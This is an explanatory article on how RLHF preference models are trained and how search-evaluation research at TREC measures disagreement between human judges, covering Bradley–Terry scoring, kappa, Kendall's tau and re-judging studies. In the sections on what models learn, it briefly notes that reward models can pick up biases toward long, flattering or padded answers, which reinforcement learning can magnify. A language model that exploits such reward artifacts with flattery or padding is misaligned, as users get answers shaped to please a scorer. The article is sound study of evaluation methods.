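# What Preference Models Learn When Human Judges Disagree

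## How preference models are trained and how search researchers measure disagreement

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores text, usually an answer from an AI system. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the AI system to give answers that people are more likely to choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

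Judges, the people who make these choices, often disagree, sometimes because they are careless and sometimes because they have different ideas of what a good answer is. A model trained on their choices might learn the target concept, which is the quality its designers had in mind, such as helpfulness. It might also learn the habits of those particular judges, or patterns that come from how the developers gathered the data.

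Search-engine researchers have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, because they rely on people to label which documents are relevant to a request, and two people often label the same documents differently. The fullest evidence comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992. Their methods for measuring disagreement suit preference models fairly well, but their conclusions are harder to transfer because they mostly used the labels to compare systems, while developers of preference models use labels for training.

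### From a choice between two answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

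In the middle step, a judge reads a prompt (the user's request or the conversation so far) and two answers from language models, then picks the better answer. Many interfaces also let the judge record how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Before training, developers commonly drop how much better the answer was and keep only which one won. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so two wrong answers still make a useful pair if one is clearer or less wrong.

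Most developers turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between two options. It rests on the assumption that each answer has an underlying strength and that human choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

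Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these chances.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for each pair is

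loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. With a three-point lead, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05, so the loss is largest when the model strongly favors the answer the judge rejected. The training program processes the pairs in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes tend to fit the model to those particular pairs.

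Disagreement enters through that average. Imagine that ten judges compare the same two answers and seven choose A. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85. But the same lead would result if all ten judges shared one standard and found the answers hard to tell apart, so that each of them would pick A seven times in ten. A divided group and a hesitant one leave the same score behind. (Theorists have shown that under some conditions the scores order answers as a Borda count would, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.)

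Real datasets seldom have ten choices per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strongly people prefer an answer, started from a dataset with four annotations per comparison and kept one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". It also left out ties, which made up about 26% of the annotations. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several opinions on each pair, so it discarded most of one dataset, in which a single labeller had handled most comparisons. By contrast, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses public datasets with multiple annotations, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. When each pair has only one label, a seven-to-three split among the judges can show up only indirectly, as inconsistency between similar pairs.

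Training records normally omit the judge's identity as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, with no field for the judge. Anything that affects a judge's choice but never reaches the model is hidden context. Identity is the clearest example, and others include the judge's instructions and time pressure. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, described reward models as learning from the aggregate preferences of many crowdworkers, and saw a conflict in reducing many people's desires to a single function. Outsiders can rarely recover the missing information. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

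Once the reward model is trained, the last step needs no human judges. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Apart from this penalty, the scores are the model's only guidance at this stage, so any mistakes in them also affect what it learns.

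### How TREC builds a test collection

At TREC, research groups run their search systems on the same material and NIST scores the results. Each round produces a test collection that other researchers can reuse. It consists of documents, topics, and labels recording which documents are relevant to which topic.

A topic is a written statement of what a person wants to find out. In the traditional format, it has a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative that explains what counts as relevant. Topic 200 is about the impact of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry. According to its narrative, both positive and negative effects count, and the industry includes dyeing, weaving, the marketing of finished goods and research. Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that NIST's own assessors (the usual word for judges in search evaluation)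 write the topics developed there, and that most of these assessors are retired intelligence analysts.

The standard collections hold 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, far too much for anyone to read in full. Reading a random sample would not help either, as the overview article *TREC* explains, because relevant documents are so rare. If 200 documents in a million are relevant, a random thousand will contain on average a fifth of one document. NIST therefore uses pooling:

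1. Each group runs its systems on every topic and sends NIST the ranked lists, called runs.
2. NIST selects some runs from each group and takes the top documents for each topic, usually the first 100.
3. It merges them and removes duplicates, which gives the pool for that topic.
4. An assessor reads the whole pool and labels each document.
5. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

That last rule is a convenient assumption, but it is sometimes false. Soboroff and Awad recount a test by Zobel, who rescored each run after deleting the relevant documents that it alone had contributed to the pool. In the fifth TREC, those documents had raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most, too little to make comparisons unfair. Shallow pools from very large collections were less fair. In 2005, one type of document crowded out the others, which biased the labels against systems that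 retrieved the less common type.

TREC also gives its assessors a fairly concrete test of relevance. According to TREC's *Data* page (2000), a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it in the report. The whole document counts as relevant if any piece of it does, however small. The early collections have only two labels, relevant and not relevant, while recent ones generally have grades of relevance.

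One person, the primary assessor, usually labels the whole pool for a topic. The primary assessor is normally the person who wrote the topic, and their labels are the official ones. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, give cost as the general reason for using a single person. Al Harbi (2016) defines secondary assessors as people who judge documents for a topic they did not originate. They work from the text of the topic, while the primary assessor can also remember what they meant by it. To study the difference, NIST collected three independent sets of labels for the topics of the fourth TREC, one from the primary assessor and two from secondary assessors. In total, 14 people took part.

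NIST then scores each run. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. A common summary, average precision, is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document retrieved, divided by the total number of relevant documents. NIST averages the results over topics, weighting each topic equally on the principle that all users matter equally.

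A made-up topic shows how changing the assessor affects the scores. The primary assessor accepts two documents, P and Q, while a secondary assessor accepts only Q.

| System | Rank of P | Rank of Q | Average precision, primary assessor | Average precision, secondary assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Z | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

X and Y both lose at least half their score, but X stays ahead of Y. Z moves from second place to first. Most search researchers would not worry about the drop for X and Y. Voorhees argues in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides, that the aim is to compare systems, so differences between judges matter only if they change the comparison. Z's move to first place would matter if it remained after averaging over all the topics.

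### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is the share of items they label the same way. It can be very misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two judges each mark ten of the same 100 documents as relevant, but only five documents are marked relevant by both. They agree on those five and on the 85 that both reject, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though each judge rejected half of the documents the other accepted.

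In these studies, search researchers have most often used overlap, which is the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. This measure leaves out documents that both judges reject. In the example, overlap is 5 out of 15, or 0.33.

Cohen's kappa deals with the problem differently, by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

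kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each accept 10% of documents at random will both accept 1% of them and both reject 81%, which makes chance agreement 0.82. If the observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

The table compares that example with two others in which the judges also disagree about exactly ten documents.

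| Documents | Both say relevant | Only one does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, few relevant | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100, about half relevant | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1,000, very few relevant | 5 | 10 | 985 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

In the last row, 900 more documents that nobody would accept raise raw agreement to 99% but leave overlap unchanged. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the authors say how they chose the documents, especially how many obvious rejections they included.

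Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose one judge's labels put five systems in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another's put them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs of systems, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two (A and B, D and E) are reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Identical orders give 1 and fully reversed orders give −1. A tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty is reversed.

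Tau gives every reversal equal weight, whether it swaps the two best systems or two nearly identical ones at the bottom. It also doesn't measure whether either set of labels is right. In its call for proposals for the 2027 round, TREC (2026) warns that correlation with its past system rankings "is not sufficient to validate a new evaluation".

### What a model could learn from judges who disagree

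A reward model trained on the preferences of judges who disagreed could end up in one of three conditions, or a mixture of them. Each condition would have effects that researchers can check for.

If the model has learned the target concept, it should agree with held-out judges, whose choices were not used in training, about as well as it agrees with the training judges. This agreement need not be very high, but it can be higher than the agreement between two people. Suppose each judge independently picks the majority's answer 80% of the time. Any two judges then agree on 68% of pairs, but a model that always picks the majority's answer agrees with each judge on 80%.

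An idiosyncrasy is a standard that one judge or a small group holds and that is not part of the target concept. A model that has learned one should agree more often with its training judges than with other judges. For example, a judge who marks down informal language in every answer could teach a model to do the same. Such a model might match its training judges on 75% of new pairs and other judges on only 62%. Both groups have to label the same pairs, and the pairs have to be new. Otherwise the gap might arise because one group labeled harder examples or because the model remembered particular labels from training.

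An artifact is a pattern that a model learns from the way people collected, pooled or modelled the labels, or from a surface feature of the text. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting, flattery and good openings. A model with an artifact will change its scores when the feature changes but the substance does not. If padding an answer with repetition raises its score, the model depends on something that hardly any judge would defend if asked directly. A search classifier could learn a similar artifact from shallow pools. If its training labels count every unread document as not relevant, it could learn to reject types of document that earlier systems rarely found.

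Agreement with held-out judges is not enough to show that a preference model has learned the target concept. The held-out judges may share the training judges' preference for long answers, in which case a model that has learned to favor length will agree equally well with both groups. Detecting this artifact requires an experiment on the answers themselves. Lower agreement with held-out judges also doesn't prove that the model has learned the training judges' idiosyncrasies. The training judges may have followed the designers' guidelines closely while the held-out judges ignored them. If so, what looks like an idiosyncrasy is the standard the designers asked for.

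### How closely search resembles preference training

In both fields, people read text and label it under instructions, usually with one person per item, and that person's label becomes the official answer. Kappa works for choices between answers much as it does for documents, and tau can compare rankings of AI systems as easily as rankings of search engines. Overlap transfers less well, because a choice between two answers has no rare category like "relevant". If judges pick the left-hand and right-hand answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

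The judges' tasks differ more. A TREC assessor with a full topic has a narrative to consult and a narrow question to answer. A judge of helpfulness has to weigh accuracy, clarity, tone, length and safety against each other, often for a one-line request. Some modern search collections have moved closer to this kind of judging. Parry and colleagues studied a 2019 collection whose topics have no descriptions or narratives and whose labels have four grades, which leaves assessors free to interpret a request in their own way.

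In search research, the person who wrote a topic has the best claim to say what it means. At TREC that person normally does the judging, with the advantage of knowing what they meant. Preference training has no settled equivalent. In Anthropic's early work, the labeller held the conversation and then chose between the replies, rather like a primary assessor. Where developers gather prompts separately, the judges are closer to secondary assessors. Lambert reports an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers, since people may reward answers that agree with them.

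The two fields differ most in how they use the labels. In a search evaluation, the same assessor judges every system on a given topic, so a strict assessor lowers all the scores. Reversals like system Z's can cancel out over fifty topics, provided that the assessors' preferences do not all favour the same kind of system. Soboroff and Awad note that TREC's rankings stayed stable when the judges changed. A reward model lacks this protection because it is trained on the labels themselves, so it can learn a preference that recurs from prompt to prompt. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the effect. A slight bonus for length might not change a ranking of finished systems, but a language model trained against that bonus for long enough will tend to write longer answers everywhere.

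In search research, assessors' labels can affect training as well as evaluation. Parry and colleagues point out that developers now often train search systems to imitate earlier systems that did well on a popular test collection, and they suspect that this fits the new systems to the opinions of that collection's original assessors. In e-discovery, the search for evidence in legal cases, assessors' labels help to find relevant material in large sets of documents. A classifier trained on these labels learns from human judgments much as a reward model does, and a researcher can ask a second assessor to label the same documents to see whose standard the classifier learned.

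## Re-judging studies in search: judges disagree but system rankings hold

One of the first tests of search methods broke down because its judges could not agree. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, recounts how two groups with rival indexing methods searched the same 15,000 documents for the same 98 requests and then judged the results separately. Even after each group reconsidered the documents the other had accepted, their agreement rate was only 30.9%. Later researchers avoided such disputes by using a single set of official labels.

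That left open whether a different judge would have picked a different winner. A few researchers have checked this by having new judges label the same documents and then ranking the same search systems with each set of labels. Saracevic found only seven such studies up to 2008.

### The early studies

Lesk and Salton published the earliest of the seven studies in 1968. Eight students or librarians wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library and information science, and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries that someone else had written. Agreement between the two sets of labels was about 30%. Lesk and Salton compared three search methods using the query writers' labels, the second judges' labels, the documents that both accepted, and the documents that either accepted. The methods ranked in the same order all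 four times, though with only three methods, the order had fairly few chances to change.

Two years later, Cleverdon's *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* tested whether new relevance judgments would change the ranking of nineteen methods for indexing aerodynamics papers, which Cleverdon had compared in a well-known earlier experiment. Three subject experts each judged the documents again for 42 questions. The correlation between the original ranking and the new ones was never below 0.921.

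Burgin (1992) used a collection of 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis, with 100 queries and four sets of labels. According to Saracevic, one set came from a researcher who had written the queries, and the other three came from nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Overall agreement was 40%. Burgin compared six ways of representing the documents and found no noticeable differences between the four sets of labels when he averaged over all the queries, but he found many on individual queries.

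Wallis and Thom (1996) did find that the ranking of two search techniques depended on whose labels they used, but they tested only seven queries, and the scores were always close.

### Voorhees's experiments at TREC

These collections were tiny by TREC's standards and contained mostly abstracts. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) repeated the test on full news articles and dozens of competing systems, extending work presented at a conference (Voorhees, 1998).

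The first experiment used the three sets of labels NIST had collected for the fourth TREC. For each topic, the two secondary assessors judged up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had marked relevant and 200 marked not relevant. If a topic had more than 200 relevant documents, the rest kept their original label in every version of the results, which makes the versions slightly more alike.

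Overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49. For all three assessors it was only 0.30, because all three had to accept a document for it to count as shared. The primary assessors also accepted more documents than the secondary ones. A university course blog, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), quotes an extreme case from the paper, in which the primary assessor for topic 219 accepted 133 documents. One secondary assessor rejected 78 of them, and the other rejected all 133 but accepted one document outside that set.

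Voorhees then built new sets of official labels by picking one of the three assessors for each of the 48 topics. She drew 100,000 of the 3^48 possible sets at random and added three more: the primary assessors' labels, the documents that at least one assessor accepted (the union) and the documents that all three accepted (the intersection). She ranked 33 systems by average precision with each set.

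The rankings were very similar. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on the experiment, reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different label sets. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so about 16 pairs switch order on average. Search researchers have since tended to treat two rankings as effectively the same when tau is 0.9 or more, a threshold that Voorhees proposed. This is only a rough guide, because tau tends to be higher when the systems differ widely in quality than when they are closely matched.

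Tau describes the whole ranking, but a researcher usually wants to know whether one particular system is better than another. For this, Voorhees used the swap probability, which is the fraction of sampled label sets in which the system that usually scores lower comes out ahead. If A beats B in 97,000 of 100,000 sets and loses in the rest, the swap probability is 0.03. The maximum is 0.5, where each system wins in half the sets and the result depends entirely on which judges' labels are used. Swaps did occur, but Saracevic describes their probability as relatively small.

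Any two of these randomly mixed sets use the same assessor on about a third of the topics, which makes their rankings more similar. Mixing also means that each assessor's habits affect only a few topics in each set. The experiment therefore shows what happens when one panel of judges replaces another, but it is less informative about a single unusual judge who labels everything.

In the second experiment, the new judges came from outside NIST, from a University of Waterloo group taking part in the sixth TREC. The group had judged more than 13,000 documents for that year's 50 TREC topics. Its judges had a third option, "iffy", which Voorhees counted as not relevant. She also left out topics with fewer than five relevant documents, because a small change in ranking can change their scores a lot. If a topic has only one relevant document, moving it from first to second place halves the average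 precision. Overlap with NIST's labels was 33%, and the 74 systems again kept nearly the same order.

A summary table by Parry and colleagues lists an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees, which do not match the figures for the fourth TREC. They most likely describe the Waterloo comparison. The table lists topics with titles, descriptions and narratives, as in the sixth TREC, while topics in the fourth had only descriptions. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 across Voorhees's two experiments, so 0.890 would be the bottom of that range. The overlap of 0.36 still differs a little from Saracevic's 33%.

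NIST got similar results with other queries, measures and kinds of assessor, and with labels decided by a group. It also applied the method to question answering, where, according to NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*, it sampled 100,003 of the 3^198 possible sets of labels.

### Why the order survives

The main reason is that systems are ranked by their average score over many topics. Suppose system X leads system Y by 0.03 in mean average precision. Suppose also that replacing the judge on a single topic shifts X's lead on that topic up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10. On one topic, the new judge would put Y ahead about 38% of the time. Averaging over n topics divides the standard deviation by the square root of n:

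| Topics | Standard deviation of the shift in X's average lead | Chance that Y overtakes X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 38% |
| 7 | 0.038 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.014 | 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern of the early studies. Burgin found large differences on individual queries that vanished when averaged over 100 queries, while Wallis and Thom used only seven queries and saw the ranking of systems change. Saracevic warns that averaging may explain the finding that judges make no difference.

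The calculation assumes that the shifts on different topics are unrelated. If the new judges' taste shifts the scores toward Y by 0.04 on every topic, Y will win no matter how many topics there are.

Judges also tend to disagree about documents that have little effect on a system's score. Lesk and Salton found that their judges differed mainly over documents that the search methods had ranked low. The documents at the top usually resembled the query closely and were easier to judge. Voorhees similarly found that systems at TREC generally ranked documents that all three assessors judged relevant above those that only one did. Average precision depends heavily on the first few results, so a disagreement about the eightieth document hardly affects it.

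Finally, every system faces the same labels, so a strict judge usually lowers all the scores together.

The scores themselves do change, and Voorhees warns in her slides that scores from two different TREC collections cannot be compared. She also notes that no human could reach the theoretical maximum of 1.0 for both precision and recall. If the documents one assessor accepts are treated as search results and scored with another assessor's labels, they reach roughly 65% precision at 65% recall. A system that matches those figures may therefore be doing about as well as a second person would. The figures reflect the same disagreement as before, because when two people accept equally many documents and share 65% of them, their overlap is 0.65 / (2 − 0.65), or 0.48.

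### When the judges are less alike

NIST's assessors had similar backgrounds and training, and the Waterloo judges were search specialists. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) studied judges who differed more widely, dividing them into three classes. Gold judges had written the topics and were experts in the search task. Silver judges were experts but had not written the topics, and bronze judges were not experts and had not written the topics. The data came from a TREC track on searching within an organization, and 33 of its 50 topics had labels from all three classes.

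Palotti and colleagues ran a related test on medical web searches. Paid medical students had produced the official labels for 42 runs. The researchers collected new labels from laypeople and from unpaid medical students who did the work as a class exercise. They also assigned labels at random 1,000 times to see how low the correlation could go.

The table gives tau on two measures for each comparison. The measures for Bailey and colleagues are an estimate of average precision and a measure that accounts for grades of relevance. Those for Palotti and colleagues are precision in the first ten results and mean average precision.

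| Labels compared | Study | Tau | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver judges | Bailey and colleagues | 0.96 and 0.94 | 2% and 3% |
| Gold and bronze judges | Bailey and colleagues | 0.73 and 0.66 | 14% and 17% |
| Paid and unpaid medical students | Palotti and colleagues | 0.81 and 0.64 | 10% and 18% |
| Paid medical students and laypeople | Palotti and colleagues | 0.67 and 0.75 | 17% and 13% |
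| Paid medical students and random labels | Palotti and colleagues | 0.42 and 0.60 | 29% and 20% |

Replacing the experts who had written the topics with experts who had not had almost no effect on the ranking of systems, but replacing them with non-experts, the bronze judges, changed the ranking more. The bronze judgments still left more than four in five pairs of systems in the same order, though a researcher using them to choose between two similar systems might well have chosen differently.

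This result can reasonably be described in different ways, and the two versions of the paper's abstract do describe it differently. The version on Microsoft's site calls test collections "not completely robust" to such a change of judge and expresses doubt that bronze judges can stand in for experts. The version in NIST's record, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), calls them "somewhat robust" and says bronze judges can be used with some caution. Both versions say gold judges are preferable.

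Palotti and colleagues also compared paid students with each other and found taus of 0.90 to 0.96. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid judge and the labels for the rest never changed. The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, while the paid students considered whether it supported the right diagnosis. Averaging does not remove a consistent difference like this.

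Carterette and Soboroff simulated systematic error by altering labels from a TREC track that collects only a few labels for each of a very large number of topics. They changed the labels as if some assessors had made serious, consistent mistakes. As Palotti and colleagues report, Carterette and Soboroff found that such errors can have a large effect on system rankings. A judge who clicks through carelessly adds noise, but one who accepts almost anything loosely connected to the topic favors systems that retrieve such documents. With few labels per topic, there are also fewer correct labels to outweigh the mistakes.

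All of these comparisons treat the gold judge as the standard. Sakai, Tao and colleagues examined that standard in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023) by acting as the gold judges themselves. They wrote the topics for a new web search collection and labeled its 10,333 topic-document pairs. Two bronze judges from different sites labeled the same pairs and were generally more willing to accept a document. When the researchers rechecked documents that they had rejected but the bronze judges had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant after all.

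A large part of the apparent bronze error was therefore gold error. However, the researchers rechecked only documents they might have wrongly rejected, and knowing that someone else had accepted a document may have made them more generous. The result therefore doesn't give an overall error rate for gold judges. It does show that the person who wrote the topic can overlook relevant documents, and Sakai and colleagues suggest hiring well-motivated bronze judges alongside gold ones where the budget allows. In their other comparisons, the bronze judges' motivation and training seemed to matter more than whether a judge was gold or bronze.

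Topic writers are not always the stricter judges. At the fourth TREC, they accepted more documents than the secondary assessors did. Sormunen (2002), whose results Saracevic summarizes, asked nine master's students to re-judge 5,271 documents from two later TREC collections. The students rejected 25% of the documents that TREC assessors had judged relevant and rated another 36% as only marginally relevant.

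### A modern collection judged again

Search collections and systems have changed since Voorhees's experiments. Parry and colleagues repeated her work on the 2019 collection from TREC's Deep Learning track. Its 43 topics come from real Bing queries and have no descriptions, and its judges graded short passages, instead of full articles, on a four-grade scale.

Eight academics who work on search acted as the new judges, two to a topic. Each graded about 1,125 passages, which included every passage the original assessors had considered at least related to the topic and a sample of those they had rejected. The new judges saw the original definitions of the grades but not the grades the assessors had given.

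Agreement between the original and new labels was low, with an overlap of about 0.15 on all four grades. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. This is close to Voorhees's figures, but the comparison is approximate because Parry and colleagues define overlap as the number of matching labels divided by the total. The new judges agreed better with each other (kappa between 0.34 and 0.47 on the two-way labels) than with the original assessors (about 0.3).

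Missing descriptions seemed a likely cause of the disagreement. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who needed only the link between the two conditions, and rejected nearly everything.

To test this explanation, the researchers chose a difficult, a middling and an easy query, based on how much judges had agreed on them before. They wrote two narratives for each query, describing what the searcher wanted, and split the judges into two groups, one per narrative. Kappa was still much lower on the difficult query than on the middling one, a gap they calculated as 79%, while the middling and easy queries differed by only 1%. Parry and colleagues concluded that ambiguity in the query itself was the largest source of disagreement, whatever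 the narrative. With only three queries, this evidence is suggestive at best. The percentages also compare different queries, so they do not measure how much a narrative helps on the same query.

System rankings held up almost as well as they had for Voorhees. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 mixed sets of labels and found a mean tau of 0.897 with the original ranking. The mean was 0.879 for sets made up only of the new judges' labels, which means that about one in seventeen pairs of systems switched order.

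Their main measure was nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result earns a gain that depends on its grade, and the measure divides that gain by a discount that grows with rank:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks 1 to 10 of gain / log2(rank + 1)

nDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, a topic might have only three passages, graded 3, 2 and 0, with the grades as gains. A system that ranks them 3, 0, 2 has a DCG of 3 + 0 + 2/2, or 4. The ideal order gives 3 + 2/1.585, or 4.26, so the system's nDCG is 4/4.26, or 0.94.

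Parry and colleagues then evaluated the new judges as if they were a search system, sorting the passages by the average of the two new grades and scoring this ranking with the original labels. It scored 0.81, plus or minus about 0.05. The best search systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 on this collection may have been fitted to the original assessors' opinions, although they knew of none that did.

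The 0.81 is better treated as a warning sign than as a ceiling, because a system that has learned the majority's view could beat it without learning anything peculiar to the original assessors. The figure measures how well two particular people, averaged together, predict a third person's grades, and it covers only the first ten results. Among the judged passages, the human rankings placed 86% of the relevant ones in the first hundred, compared with 67% for two of the strongest systems, though the judges had the advantage of having read every passage they ranked.

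A few systems can also move far in the rankings even when tau is high for the whole field. Systems that rely on matching words barely changed places under the new labels. The least stable systems either used a large language model to reorder the results of a simpler search or were trained to imitate such a model (distillation). Some pairs of a language-model system and another neural system often swapped places even though their scores were clearly different.

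If developers had tuned recent systems to the original labels, we would expect those systems to fall in the rankings under new labels, and several did. Runs that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results of BM25, a standard word-matching formula, dropped significantly. The same model was more stable when it started from the results of a stronger neural system. Parry and colleagues think this is probably because these models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from larger ones and trained to resist this effect, often rose in the rankings. Sensitivity to passage order explains the pattern at least as well as overfitting to one set of judges does.

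### A stable order and the right labels

Most of these studies changed the judge and kept the definition of relevance. Voorhees changed the definition in 2001, using 50 web search topics on which assessors marked documents as relevant or highly relevant. According to Saracevic, the systems that were best at finding highly relevant documents were not the ones that were best at finding relevant documents in general. System rankings can therefore stay the same when the judges change and still depend on what the organizers ask the judges to look for.

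Another reason for caution is that random labels in Palotti and colleagues' study, which contained no information about relevance, still produced a system ranking with a tau of 0.60 against the official one on mean average precision. This is probably because a run that retrieves many of the judged documents tends to do well whichever of them are labeled relevant. Some of the agreement between two rankings can therefore come from the systems and the pool rather than from the judges' understanding of the topic.

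Re-judging provides good evidence that a comparison between systems does not depend on one person's opinions, at least when the judges have similar expertise and there are enough topics. It cannot show that any of the judges' labels capture the target concept, because all the judges may miss the same factual errors.

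## Why judges disagree: error, interpretation, taste and missing opinions

Why judges disagree matters more when training a reward model than when ranking search systems. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the training data grow, but the effect of a standard that some judges apply consistently does not.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether judges disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. If all judges share one standard for choosing between two answers, but each picks the wrong answer 16% of the time at random, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of judges consistently hold the opposite view, two judges drawn at random still agree 73% of the time. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by having the same judges answer the same question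 twice, because judges who make random mistakes will sometimes change their answers.

| Group of judges | Two judges agree | A judge agrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| All make random errors 16% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| 16% consistently hold the opposite view | 73% | 100% |
| All make random errors 8% of the time, and 10% hold the opposite view | 73% | 85% |

The repeat test works only if judges don't remember their first answer. Perfect consistency also doesn't prove that a judge understood the task, since someone who misreads the instructions the same way each time will score 100%.

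### Judges who contradict themselves

Search collections contain an accidental version of this test. News agencies reissue stories and websites copy each other's pages, so TREC assessors sometimes had to label two nearly identical documents. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for these pairs in eight years of TREC labels. Assessors had contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the pairs with at least one copy labeled relevant. In one web collection, the figure rose to 24% when the researchers also counted changes between partially and highly relevant.

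Because these percentages leave out pairs that an assessor rejected twice, they amount to an overlap of 0.81 to 0.85 between an assessor's first and second judgments. Voorhees found an overlap of only 0.42 to 0.49 between different assessors at the fourth TREC. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), Webber, Chandar and Carterette corrected for how NIST sampled documents for re-judging and estimated that overlaps with the primary assessor were even lower across the whole pool, at 0.30 and 0.35. The collections differ, and assessors may have remembered some duplicates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that random inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement between people.

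Assessors contradicted themselves more often when they had judged many other documents between two copies of the same document. In the sixth TREC, the copies were an average of 133 documents apart when the judgments were inconsistent, compared with 32 when they were consistent. Assessors seemed to be more consistent when they saw similar documents in between, perhaps because these reminded them of their earlier decision. They also tended to repeat the label they had just given. Most contradictions involved borderline cases. In the two web collections, 82% and 72% of contradictions were changes between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

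The method of judging may also affect how often judges contradict themselves. On the same topics, the University of Waterloo judges did so on 8% of pairs and NIST's assessors on 16%. The Waterloo judges found documents through their own searches, so they probably saw similar ones close together.

Scholer and colleagues also ranked search systems twice, once with the relevant documents from the first half of each topic's judging and once with those from the second half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.40 to 0.70, and in most collections it was significantly lower than for random halves. Assessors' standards may have drifted as they worked, but the two halves also contained different kinds of document, because NIST had sorted the documents by identifier, which grouped news articles by source.

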